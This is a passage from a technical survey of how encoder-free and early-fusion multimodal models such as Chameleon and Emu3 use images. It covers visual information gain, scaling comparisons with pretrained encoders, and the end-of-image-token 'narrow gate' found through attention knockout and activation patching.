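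In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained an early-fusion model with eight experts per layer and recorded the share $p$ of each expert's tokens that came from images. They scored each layer by averaging $1 - H(p)$ over its experts, where $H$ is the binary entropy. The score is 1 if every expert handles a single modality and 0 if all of them handle both equally. It was highest in the first layers, fell towards the middle and rose again at the end. Vision experts therefore seem to form where an implicit encoder would be, even though the router's design doesn't separate images from text.

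### How much of the loss depends on the image?

A model can get better at predicting the text beside images without using the images. Answers about invoices contain dates and amounts in familiar formats, and a model can learn these formats from text alone. Ge and colleagues therefore measure what the image itself contributes. They score the same text three times, once with the real image, once with its 32 by 32 pixel patches shuffled, and once with a plain grey image of the same size. The increase in loss from the real image to the grey one is the visual information gain:

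$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{grey}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{grey}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}}\right)}_{\text{global information}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}\right)}_{\text{layout information}}$$

The shuffled loss cancels on the right-hand side, so the split is exact. Global information is what the model gets from patches in random order, such as colours, textures and the shapes of single letters. Layout information is what it loses when the patches are shuffled, such as the order of letters in a word or the position of a button on a screen. Much of ordinary object recognition also depends on layout, since an object such as a cat on a sofa covers many patches.

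Ge and colleagues trained encoder-free models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. They also trained the 323-million-parameter model with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder in front. These are the two versions' results on scanned documents, which the study calls OCR images, in nats per text token:

| | No encoder | Frozen SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with grey image | 1.62 | 1.75 |
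| Loss with shuffled image | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Loss with real image | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| Global information | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Layout information | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Without an encoder, the patches alone, ignoring their arrangement, lower the loss from 1.62 to 1.58 nats, and their arrangement lowers it by another 0.06. The whole image therefore removes only 6% of the loss. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder, the image removes 47%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the arrangement, which makes the correct token about twice as probable.

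Between 1 and 40 billion training tokens, the encoder-free model's loss on these documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats. The image never contributed more than 0.11 nats during that period, so almost all of the improvement was in language.

Global information appeared earlier in training than layout information. After the first billion tokens, the encoder-free models had 0.30 to 0.50 nats of global information on captioned photographs, but at most 0.03 nats of layout information on these and below 0.005 on documents. By 40 billion tokens, layout information had reached 0.21 to 0.27 nats on captioned photographs but only 0.04 to 0.07 on documents, where larger models were no better than smaller ones. The models had half of their final layout information after 7 to 13 billion tokens on captioned photographs and charts, and after 20 to 23 billion on screenshots.

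Grey and shuffled images are unlike anything in the training data, which could explain part of the increase in loss. Ge and colleagues checked this by substituting an image of another document. The loss rose by 0.09 nats without the encoder and 0.89 with it, compared with 0.10 and 0.82 for the grey image. They also counted how often the model ranked the correct digit first in answers about documents. The real image raised this share from 66% to 70% without the encoder and from 62% to 90% with it.

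Two models with the same loss can use images differently. Ge and colleagues trained the smallest model twice on the same number of tokens, once with 128 sequences per training step and once with 512. Both ended at a loss of 1.43 nats on image-text data. On captions, the small-batch model had 0.27 nats of layout information and 0.34 of global information, while the large-batch model had 0.20 and 0.52. The small-batch model was also better at locating things on a screen, getting 44.6% of the leading digits of screen coordinates right, compared with 39.5% for the large-batch model.

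### Sudden drop or steady growth?

The two studies differ on how visual processing develops. Chen and colleagues saw a sharp drop in the loss, but Ge and colleagues saw none within 40 billion tokens. The layout information in Ge and colleagues' models grew steadily, roughly as a power of the number of training tokens, with an exponent of about 0.7 on documents. If that growth continued, the 323-million-parameter model would need more than 900 billion tokens to match the version with SigLIP 2.

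Short training may explain why the smallest model showed no drop. In the digitised curves, a model with 158 million active parameters dropped only at about 46 billion tokens, after the point where Ge and colleagues stopped. But models with 300 million to 1 billion active parameters dropped at 28 to 36 billion tokens, and three of the models without a drop are in that size range. The studies also used different data and optimisers, and the models that dropped have many more total parameters because of their experts, so any of these differences could matter.

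It is also unclear what improved during the drop. The rise in attention suggests that the model began to use images, but attention to a token does not prove that its content affects the answer. Measuring the three losses just before and after the drop would show whether the gain was in layout information, global information or language. A jump in layout information would mean that an implicit encoder can form quickly, and the checkpoints around the jump would help show which layers change.

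### What does a pretrained encoder add?

Ge and colleagues conclude that the encoder's advantage is layout information. When they shuffled the image patches, the versions with and without SigLIP 2 differed in loss by at most 0.04 nats on five of six image types. The advantage appeared only when the patches were in order. On documents, the encoder lowered the loss with the real image by 0.60 nats, and its lead in layout information was 0.63.

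The experiment shows that the encoder's benefit depends on an intact image, but that benefit may not come only from layout information. SigLIP 2 was trained on intact images and may work less well on shuffled ones. It might describe single patches better in a normal image and lose that ability when their surroundings make no sense, and this loss would also be counted as layout information.

A model with a vision encoder also takes time to learn to read. With a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, layout information on documents was 0.10 nats after one billion tokens and rose to 0.70 over the rest of training. The encoder's features were available from the start, but the language model had to learn to use them.

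Could something cheaper have the same effect? Ge and colleagues tried three changes to their smallest model, and none improved its reading of documents:

- Nearly doubling the share of document text in training left layout information at 0.04 nats, the same as before. The model saw the same documents more often, so a larger variety of documents might still help.
- Patches of 16 by 16 pixels lowered it to 0.01 nats. Each image then takes up four times as many tokens, so the model saw about a third as many images for the same amount of training.
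- A trainable copy of SigLIP 2's architecture, starting from random weights, had 0.007 nats after 8 billion tokens, compared with 0.018 for the plain projection. With the pretrained weights, the figure at that point was 0.47.

The last result separates the effect of the encoder's architecture from that of its pretraining, but only early in training. The run stopped well before the larger models in the other study dropped.

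Shukor and colleagues did much longer runs. They trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, and compared early-fusion models with models that have a separate vision encoder. Both kinds started entirely from random weights. They reached about the same loss for the same compute, though early fusion did slightly better at small budgets.

The two batch sizes show that equal loss does not prove equal use of the image, but the models also answered questions about equally well. After further training on instructions, early-fusion models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on five sets of questions about images, and models with an encoder averaged 46.8%. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, they scored 28.1% and 25.8%. The similar results may not extend to dense text, because the main runs used images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is too small for most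 documents.

Shukor and colleagues also started an early-fusion model and an encoder-based model from a pretrained language model, and gave the encoder-based one pretrained CLIP weights. The early-fusion model could still catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images, but the gap was harder to close on image captions.

A separate encoder brings no clear benefit when it starts from random weights. Pretrained encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP 2 start far ahead because they have already processed billions of images, whereas an encoder-free model has to learn to process images during its own training. This matters for interpretability because differences between an encoder-free model and LLaVA may come from how many images each has effectively learned from, rather than from the missing encoder itself.

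### Do encoder-free models catch up?

Chen and colleagues predict that they do. They fitted the best loss at each compute budget $C$ with the formula

$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = E + K C^{-\gamma}$$

where $E$ is a floor that no model can go below. The exponent $\gamma$ was 0.378 without an encoder and 0.300 with one, so the encoder-free models started behind but improved faster. At the largest budget in the fit, $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, they still needed about 1.6 times as much compute for the same loss. The fitted curves cross at $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations, with an 80% interval from $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{22}$. For comparison, Kimi K2.5 took roughly $10^{25}$.

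This crossing is an extrapolation to six times the largest budget tested, and the interval covers only uncertainty within the fitted model. All but the smaller encoder-free models also train on about 30 billion tokens before their drop. This slow phase took up 58% of the image-text compute at the smallest budget and 22% at the largest, so encoder-free models appear to improve faster partly because the phase takes a smaller share of larger budgets. When Ge and colleagues subtracted 20 billion tokens from each encoder-free run and fitted the curves again, the crossing moved to $3 \times 10^{22}$. When they subtracted the whole slow phase, the curves no longer crossed, so encoder-free models might keep getting closer without ever overtaking.

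The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train SigLIP 2, which Ge and colleagues estimate at $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations or more. That exceeds the predicted crossing point, although developers train the encoder only once and can reuse it in many models.

In at least one comparison, an encoder-free model overtook its counterpart with an encoder on image understanding during training. *Tuna-2* (2026) compares versions of a model that both understands and generates images. The version with a pretrained encoder led early in training on three tests of image understanding, including one for reading text. By the end, the encoder-free version led on most image-understanding tests, while the version with the encoder remained equal or slightly better at generating images.

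Large public encoder-free models have also closed most of the gap in layout information. Ge and colleagues ran their measurement on 19 public checkpoints, using the same scanned documents. Gemma 4 12B had 0.53 to 0.76 nats, depending on the release, the prompt format and the number of visual tokens, and the final versions of NEO and Mono-InternVL also fell within that range. Recent encoder-based models had 0.65 to 0.82 nats. But LLaVA-1.5, which has an encoder and was the subject of many of the experiments described earlier, had only 0.19 nats, probably because it shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels.

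In the Gemma family, with about 260 visual tokens per document, the instruction-tuned 12B model scored 0.62 nats and the 26B model, which has a vision encoder, scored 0.82. The 12B model's score rose to 0.76 when it received about 1,080 tokens per document, so part of its apparent weakness in reading comes from shrinking the image before it reaches the model.

The developers of Mono-InternVL and NEO have released checkpoints from several stages of training, which show layout information on documents growing in real models:

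| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Final release, if later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono-InternVL-2B | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| NEO-2B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| NEO-9B | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.60 | – |

Even the first stages are well above the 0.04 to 0.07 nats of the small models. *From Pixels to Words* describes NEO's three training stages. The first trained new early layers (12 in the 2B model and 6 in the 9B model) and some extra attention weights from scratch on 345 million captioned images, while the language model's original weights stayed frozen. The second trained all weights on 40 million examples, 15% of them for reading text. The third used 4 million instructions.

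NEO-9B gained most in the second stage, but the unfrozen weights, reading data and extra training came together, so their effects can't be separated. NEO-2B's figures are less reliable because its loss with a grey image also fell by 0.76 nats between the first two stages. A pretrained language model is probably not essential, since Gemma 4 12B reached a similar level and appears to have been trained from scratch.

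Benchmarks also suggest that reading comes last. *From Pixels to Words* compares NEO-9B with an encoder-based model built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B. NEO-9B scored slightly higher on the college-level questions of MMMU (54.6% vs. 54.1%), but lower on InfoVQA, which asks about text-heavy infographics (60.9% vs. 75.0%), and on OCRBench, a test of reading (77.7% vs. 85.3%).

The predictions by topic support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up first on science and mathematics problems, then on charts, and much later on screenshots, documents and captions. They reason that a problem with a simple diagram depends mostly on language once the model has extracted a few symbols. Ge and colleagues found the smallest gap in layout information on science figures (0.15 nats), then charts (0.35), with captions, documents and screenshots at 0.50 to 0.67.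 The agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different models and data. Captions are among the slow categories because recognising what is in a natural photograph, like reading, takes a long time to learn.

### Choosing a checkpoint to study

Small models are useful for interpretability because researchers can train them with little compute and save checkpoints along the way. But a small or early encoder-free model may do little visual processing. Suppose a researcher uses attention knockout on the 323-million-parameter model to block the text from attending to a scanned document. The loss would probably rise by only about 0.1 nats, because the image contributes no more than that. The model hardly uses the page, but the researcher could mistake the small rise for evidence that the information takes another route.

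Researchers can rule this out by measuring the loss with real, shuffled and grey images, which takes only three runs over a fixed set of examples. A low or falling loss alone does not rule it out. The test should use the same type of image as the planned experiment. On charts, including the image lowers the same small model's loss by about 37%, mostly through layout, so that model could be a reasonable subject for a study of how transformers process charts.

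The measurement covers only information that affects the text. A probe might identify objects from the visual tokens even when the gain is close to zero, so a model with a good probe score at an early checkpoint may still answer without using the image.

The public checkpoints from Mono-InternVL's training stages may be the best place to study how reading develops. Layout information on documents rises from 0.27 to 0.72 nats between the first and last checkpoints, while the loss with a grey image barely changes. If researchers find attention heads that the final model needs for reading, they can switch off the same heads at each earlier stage. Any heads that already matter in the first stage would reflect what the model learned from captions, so the candidates for reading itself would be those that start to matter later.

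## How does image information reach the text?

A text token can use an image only by attending to the visual tokens, or to another position that has already collected information from them. In adapter-based models, information reaches the text from many visual tokens, either directly or through the words of the question. In Chameleon, most of it passes through a single position, the end-of-image token, which comes right after the last visual token. Serra and colleagues found this bottleneck and call it a narrow gate.

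The study compared Chameleon 7B, Chameleon 34B and Emu3 with four models whose visual tokens come from a semantic encoder or tokenizer. Of these four, LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral output only text, while Janus and VILA-U also generate images.

### How far apart are image and text representations?

The researchers first measured the modality gap, the separation between image and text representations inside a model. They ran 10,000 captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset through each model, once with the image first and once with the captions first. In each run, they took the residual stream at a random position in the second input. They then compared the image vectors with the text vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular.

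In Chameleon, the median similarity stayed below 0.1 at every layer. In LLaVA-OneVision and Emu3, it started at about 0.2. It then rose to 0.5 in the final layers of LLaVA-OneVision, but fell towards 0 in Emu3, apart from a small rise in the last layer.

The second measurement grouped the vectors into clusters without using their labels and checked whether each cluster contained only one modality. The homogeneity score is

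$$h = 1 - \frac{H(\text{modality} \mid \text{cluster})}{H(\text{modality})}$$

where $H$ is entropy. A score of 1 means that no cluster mixes image and text. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 throughout. LLaVA-OneVision fell from almost 1 to about 0.6, and Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U also mixed the modalities more than Chameleon and Emu3 did.

A score of 0.6 still means considerable separation. If there were equal numbers of image and text vectors, clusters that were each about 92% one modality would give this score. *Through the LENS* (2026), which divides the residual stream into many small regions, also found limited mixing in LLaVA. No regions were mixed at layer 8, and only 5.7% were mixed at layer 29.

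The low cosine similarity in Chameleon does not rule out shared concepts either. Suppose an image vector and a text vector have perpendicular main components of length 1 and share a "cat" component of length 0.3 that is perpendicular to both. Their cosine similarity is then $0.09/1.09 \approx 0.08$, which is within the range measured in Chameleon.

Using one vocabulary for image codes and words does not seem to close the gap between image and text vectors. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that it does, because both kinds of token get their vectors from the same embedding table. But Chameleon has such a table, and its image and text vectors are nearly perpendicular from the start. The table has separate rows for words and image codes, and nothing forces them to be similar. *TorchUMM* (2026) likewise found the smallest gap in OmniGen2, the least unified model it compared.

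The direction that separates the modalities also has a function, at least in Chameleon and Emu3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, computed the difference between the average word embedding and the average image-code embedding in Chameleon-7B. With $v$ for this direction, scaled to length 1, they removed it from the residual stream at layer 5:

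$$h \leftarrow h - (h^{\top}v)\,v$$

All the prompts were text. Removing the direction lowered accuracy on following directions through a described space by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6. Removing other directions that carried as much of the activation did not have this selective effect. In Emu3, removing a direction computed separately at each layer produced a similar contrast of 20.8 points between the two kinds of task. The separation therefore does more than label each token's modality, but this experiment does not test how information gets from an image to the text.

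A model can have a modality gap without a narrow gate. An attention head multiplies each vector by learned matrices before adding it to another position, so a head could move content from hundreds of visual tokens into the region that text uses. Finding out which positions Chameleon uses required looking at attention and at the content of individual tokens.

### Which token holds the content of the image?

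A token that passes image information to the text should receive a lot of attention from text positions and contain information about what the image shows. Serra and colleagues tested for both with 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by the words "This animal is a". For each image position, they averaged the attention from text positions across all heads, then scaled these averages to add up to 1.

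An even split of attention across 1,024 visual tokens would give each less than 0.1%. In Chameleon, a few positions each received more than 1%, including the end-of-image token and the last visual token. In LLaVA-OneVision, most of the attention went to ordinary visual tokens.

Heavy attention alone says little about content, so the researchers also measured neighbourhood overlap. For each photograph $i$, they took the vector at a chosen position, found the $k = 30$ photographs with the most similar vectors there, and counted how many showed the same kind of animal:

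$$\chi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $y_i$ is the kind of animal. Chance is about 0.01.

In Chameleon-7B, the overlap at the end-of-image token was close to 0 in the first five layers, passed 0.4 by layer 9 and stayed above it. Ordinary visual tokens rose to about 0.2 at layer 8 and fell below 0.1 from layer 15. The last visual token stayed near 0 throughout, despite the attention it received. In Pixtral, by contrast, ordinary visual tokens started at 0.24 and rose steadily to 0.44.

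These depths fit the noise experiment by Ogata and Nakashima, in which corrupting Chameleon's visual tokens stopped having an effect between layers 8 and 11. By then, the end-of-image token already encodes the animal's identity.

The visual tokens together may hold much more information about the image than we would infer from their low overlap of 0.1. The researchers scored each position separately and then averaged the scores, so a token that covers grass lowers the image's score even if the tokens around it represent a zebra.

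In Janus, the end-of-image token also contains a lot of information about the animal from the earliest layers on, but the model's answers don't depend on that token at all. This shows why the next step was necessary.

### What happens when the routes are blocked?

The researchers used attention knockout to block one of two routes in every layer. In one condition, text positions could not attend to the end-of-image token. In the other, it was the only image position they could attend to. The end-of-image token could still collect information from the image in both conditions.

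The table shows the model's accuracy on VQAv2 questions and how closely its captions match human captions on MS-COCO. Each test used 2,000 examples.

| Model | VQAv2, normal | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked | MS-COCO, normal | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
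| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Blocking access to the end-of-image token nearly destroys Chameleon-7B's captions, while blocking the image's other 1,024 tokens leaves more than half of the caption score. Chameleon-34B also depends on the end-of-image token, and its caption score falls from 0.47 to 0.01 without it. In the four models with semantic visual tokens, blocking the end-of-image token does less damage than blocking the other image tokens.

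The animal photographs give the clearest contrast. The researchers measured neighbourhood overlap at the last text position, just before the model names the animal. In Chameleon-7B it was 0.46 normally, 0.01 when they blocked the end-of-image token, and 0.47 when they blocked all the other image tokens. The direct route from the visual tokens therefore had no measurable effect on this task.

Captioning and question answering rely partly on text attending directly to the visual tokens. When this attention is blocked, Chameleon-7B's score drops by 0.21 on captions and 0.11 on VQAv2. One likely reason is that the image comes before the question, so the end-of-image token's summary of the picture can't be tailored to what the user asks. The summary can include that the picture shows a dog on a beach, but may leave out the colour of the dog's collar.

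Much of this second contribution seems to come from the last visual token. When the researchers blocked only that token in Chameleon-7B, the caption score fell from 0.48 to 0.32 and VQAv2 accuracy from 0.51 to 0.42. These losses are almost as large as those from blocking all the visual tokens. The researchers conclude that no special position besides the end-of-image token plays a significant role, but Chameleon-7B seems to have a second, smaller gate. In Chameleon-34B, blocking the last visual token changed the scores by only 0.01.

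Blocking the last visual token might do harm even if the token holds no useful content. Attention weights add up to 1, so blocking a position that normally receives a large share shifts that share to other positions, which can disturb the computation. Blocking ten random visual tokens did little harm, but random tokens receive little attention, so this control does not rule out that explanation.

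The VQAv2 scores also need a baseline, because many of the answers can be guessed ("yes" is often right). With their visual tokens blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U still score 0.37 to 0.39, although their caption scores show that hardly any image information gets through. A model that drops from 0.57 to about 0.4 may therefore have lost most of its access to the image. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus drop to 0.00, which is worse than guessing, so the block must have also disrupted their ability to answer.

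### Replacing the end-of-image token

Activation patching avoids the problem with attention weights because it changes what a position contains without blocking attention to it. The researchers chose 20 kinds of animal, with 100 photographs of each, and paired the animals, for example flamingo with great grey owl. They ran the model on a photograph of one animal in a pair, but replaced the end-of-image token's activation with the one from a photograph of the other.

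In Chameleon-7B, making the end-of-image token carry information about a different animal switched the predicted animal 75% of the time, even though the text could still attend to the visual tokens of the original photograph. So when the two routes disagree about the animal, the model's answer usually follows the end-of-image token. Unlike knockout, this shows which route the model normally uses.

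Patching different layers also shows when the information moves. In the first layers of Chameleon-7B, replacing the activation had no effect, because the token did not yet contain any information from the image and later layers added information about the original animal. The effect was largest at layer 15 of 32, where the overlap between the patched output distribution and the one for the other photograph reached 0.86. The effect fell quickly after about layer 22 and was close to the baseline at the end, because the image information had already reached the text.

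In a second version, the researchers replaced the token's contribution to attention from a chosen layer onwards. Starting at the first layer gave an overlap of about 0.95, but starting after about layer 26 made almost no difference. The transfer of image information to the text in Chameleon-7B is therefore complete by then, and the last six layers use information already present at the text positions.

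The experiment covers only the kind of animal, so it does not show that the end-of-image token controls colours, numbers or positions. The VQAv2 results suggest that its control over such details is weaker. A useful extension would be to patch between two photographs of the same animal that differ in one detail and then ask about that detail.

### Emu3 is a mixed case

In Emu3, image information reaches the text through both the end-of-image token and the visual tokens, although Serra and colleagues group the model with Chameleon. Blocking the end-of-image token halves Emu3's caption score, from 0.63 to 0.32, while blocking the visual tokens lowers it by only 0.09. On VQAv2, blocking the visual tokens has the larger effect. It reduces accuracy to 0.42, compared with 0.48 for blocking the end-of-image token, a difference too large to be noise in 2,000 questions. If Emu3 would score about 0.4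 by guessing, as Pixtral and VILA-U do, the visual tokens are its main route for answering questions.

The result comes from a version of Emu3 that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released separate versions for generating images and answering questions about them. To get one model that does both, as Chameleon does, the researchers fine-tuned the image-generating version on 37,500 examples from VQAv2 and MS-COCO and 150,000 instructions written for LLaVA.

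This training could have changed the route, because its many questions about details might have taught the model to draw information directly from the visual tokens. The narrow gate for captions may also have been weaker or stronger before the fine-tuning. Applying the same two blocks to the official question-answering version would show whether the mixed pattern comes from Emu3 itself or from the fine-tuning.

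Another possible reason is the number of visual tokens. Emu3 uses about four times as many as Chameleon for the same image, but the end-of-image token's vector has 4,096 numbers in both Emu3 and Chameleon-7B. A finer description of the image may be harder to summarise in one vector.

### Fine-tuning can remove the bottleneck

The researchers also tried to remove the narrow gate. They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 while masking the end-of-image token from the text, so the models could reduce the loss only by getting the image information elsewhere. The models learned to do this, and the narrow gate disappeared.

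This took very little training. The data were 15,000 examples, half from VQAv2 and half from the LLaVA instructions, and the models saw each one once, in about 117 steps. The original weights stayed fixed. Training used LoRA, a method that adds a product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here, $r = 128$ and $\alpha = 256$. If $W$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the addition has about 6% as many trainable numbers as $W$.

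A short period of further training can replace the narrow gate without changing the number of layers, the tokenizer, the shared vocabulary or the causal order of the tokens. None of these features therefore forces image information through one position. Instead, the model learns the narrow gate during training.

The speed of the change suggests that the visual tokens already contained most of the information needed for the text, since 117 steps are probably too few for a model to relearn object recognition. It also makes the Emu3 result harder to interpret, because if 15,000 examples are enough to create a new route, the 187,500 examples in the earlier fine-tuning could have created one too. However, that training did not block the old route, so a new one was less necessary.

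It is still unclear whether the text would return to the end-of-image token or keep using the visual tokens if researchers removed the mask after fine-tuning. A return would mean that the old route is still intact and the model only learned a backup.

A finding about the base model may not hold for a fine-tuned version. The knockout test takes only a few runs and is worth repeating after each stage of training.

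### Three possible causes

If the architecture does not determine the bottleneck, something in the training must favour it. Serra and colleagues consider three ways Chameleon and Emu3 differ from the other models: they learn to generate images, they train from scratch on images and text, and their tokenizers represent images at a low level, close to pixels. The table adds two encoder-free models to show which combinations of these features are missing.

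| Model | Generates images | Transformer trained from scratch | Low-level image input | Main route to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Yes | End-of-image token |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | End-of-image token for captions, visual tokens for questions |
| Janus | Yes | No | No | Visual tokens |
| VILA-U | Yes | No | No | Visual tokens |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral | No | No | No | Visual tokens |
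| Gemma 4 12B | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| EVE | No | No | Yes | Not tested |

Generating images is not enough to stop a model from using its visual tokens, because Janus and VILA-U generate images and still use theirs. Janus is the weaker counterexample because it processes the images it is asked about with SigLIP and uses a separate encoder for the images it generates, so the visual tokens in these experiments are not the kind it learns to predict. VILA-U uses one kind of visual token for both purposes, but SigLIP was used in building its tokenizer, which gives these tokens more semantic content than Chameleon's.

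Image generation may still be part of the cause. In Chameleon, every visual token must predict the next image code. In the later layers, its residual stream may fill with information about that code, which would explain why the animal's identity fades from the visual tokens after layer 8. The end-of-image token is the first position where the next token can be text, so gathering information there would help the model predict a caption. In VILA-U, predicting the next token may require semantic information, so the visual tokens could remain useful to the text through the final layers. This explanation requires both image generation and a low-level tokenizer, and no experiment has tested it directly.

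Training from scratch could also matter, because a pretrained language model already has attention heads that collect details from many earlier words. When developers add images, these heads can collect details from visual tokens in the same way. A model that starts from random weights has no such heads, and might learn early in training to summarize the image at one token position. But among the models tested, those trained from scratch are also the only ones with low-level tokenizers, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

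Testing the remaining encoder-free models could show what a narrow gate depends on. If Gemma 4 12B has one, image generation is not necessary, since Gemma outputs only text. If EVE has one as well, training from scratch is not necessary either, because EVE started from Vicuna. If neither has one, the most likely explanation is that a narrow gate requires image generation or discrete codes. Testing EVE would also require checking the special token at the start of its image, which could serve as the gate instead.

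Controlled training would give a cleaner answer than comparing finished models. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) has a suitable design. It continues training one language model, Qwen3, on images and text while varying the image tokenizer. Running the two knockout conditions on each resulting model would isolate the effect of the tokenizer. Turning off the loss on image codes in one run would isolate the effect of image generation. Every run starts from Qwen3, so measuring the effect of training from scratch would require a separate experiment.

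### Has anyone found the same bottleneck since?

No direct replication or counterexample seems to have appeared in 2026. Several studies have examined parts of the question, mostly in other kinds of models.

The closest parallel is Inkling-Small, in which Harwath and colleagues found that the boundary tokens change most with cross-modal context. Inkling outputs only text, so finding a narrow gate in it would be evidence that a narrow gate does not require image generation. But the researchers compared activations and did not block any attention, so the finding does not show which tokens the answers depend on.

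*PACE* (2026) offers indirect evidence from models that take in raw image patches. It removes visual tokens at three depths after the early layers, keeping those the text attends to most. With 25% of the tokens left, SAIL-7B's score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, fell only from 70.1 to 68.3. The score of Qwen3-VL, which has a vision encoder, fell from 78.4 to 69.1.

We would expect this if the image information in SAIL had already moved into a boundary token, but also if neighbouring patches repeat each other. The comparison with Qwen3-VL favours SAIL because the developers designed the method for models without an encoder. The loss was larger on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with figures, where SAIL dropped from 57.0 to 50.6, so at least some details seem to stay in the visual tokens. Removing all the visual tokens after a given layer, while keeping the boundary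 tokens, would distinguish a boundary token acting as a gate from redundancy among the patches.

In the encoder-free model in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, text came to give visual tokens a large share of its attention, which suggests a distributed route. However, attention weights are weak evidence for or against such a route. *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (2026) reports that separator tokens attract a steady share of attention in diffusion-based image generators, but this does not show that those tokens carry image content.

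Boundary tokens can also matter without carrying any image content. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026), removing the tokens that separate images in a prompt lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 53.5%, and replacing them with other special tokens lowered it to 53.9%. These tokens seem to keep the images apart. Under causal attention, a start-of-image token could hardly carry the content of the image it introduces, because it comes before that image. A drop in accuracy after blocking a boundary token is therefore not enough to establish a narrow gate. The patching experiment has to show that the token's content changes the answer.

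The order of image and text in the prompt also matters. All the knockout and patching results for Chameleon come from prompts with the image first. Gemma's standard format puts the text first, so its end-of-image token can attend to the question and collect only the details that the question asks for. The token might then pass on the colour of a collar as easily as the kind of animal. Testing Gemma with both orders would show whether a gate exists and whether the information it passes on depends on the question.

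## Do images and text share representations in one transformer?

An early-fusion model such as Chameleon applies the same weights to pieces of an image and to words. Image and text vectors in Chameleon are still nearly perpendicular, and in both Chameleon and Emu3 they form completely separate clusters, although one might expect shared weights to give a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" similar vectors. Other experiments suggest that images and text do share some representations. For example, researchers made Chameleon report the wrong colour for part of an image by inserting vectors that belong to colour words.

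These results are compatible because "sharing" has at least three meanings. Image and text vectors can be close together, so that the vector for a cat photograph is closer to the vector for "cat" than to the vector for "lorry". They can be interchangeable, so that a vector from a text run has the same effect when a researcher puts it into an image run. Or the model can use the same direction in the residual stream to process both, so that removing it impairs both.

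Vectors can be interchangeable without being nearby. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part that all inputs of its modality have in common and a part for the concept:

$$h_{\text{image}} = m_{\text{image}} + s_{\text{cat}}, \qquad h_{\text{text}} = m_{\text{text}} + s_{\text{cat}}$$

If $m_{\text{image}}$ and $m_{\text{text}}$ are large and perpendicular, the image and text vectors for "cat" are far apart. But the difference between the text vectors for "cat" and "dog" is $s_{\text{cat}} - s_{\text{dog}}$, because $m_{\text{text}}$ cancels. Adding this difference to the vector of a dog photograph gives the vector of a cat photograph.

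### Are images close to their captions?

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that language models place inputs with similar meanings near one another in their middle layers, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, computer code, sound or images. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain connects knowledge from different senses. Only two of the models they tested, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, accept images.

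For 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, they measured how much more similar an image is to its own caption than to the caption of another photograph:

$$\cos(h_{\text{image}}, h_{\text{own caption}}) - \cos(h_{\text{image}}, h_{\text{other caption}})$$

On average, the difference was positive in both models. It can be positive even when the modality gap is large. In the earlier example, the cat image and the cat text have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, but the same image and a text about a lorry would have a similarity of 0.

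The Chameleon result may also be weak evidence about individual patches. Wu and colleagues compared translated sentences using the vectors at the last position. If they did the same for images, they may have measured the end-of-image token or the last visual token.

In logit lens tests of individual patches, LLaVA's top word for plain red, green, blue or black images was the right colour up to about 20% of the time in the middle layers. In photographs, LLaVA's patches also matched the names of the objects they showed much better than randomly chosen object names. Chameleon's did so at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chameleon's patches matched the nouns of their own caption better than those of an unrelated caption, but this is a looser test.

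When Llama-3 processes Chinese text, the logit lens ranks the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word from layer 17 until almost the last layer. Wu and colleagues did not run this test on images because many models have no image tokens in their vocabulary. Chameleon has 8,192 of them, so researchers could check whether the logit lens ranks a fitting word above the next image token in its middle layers.

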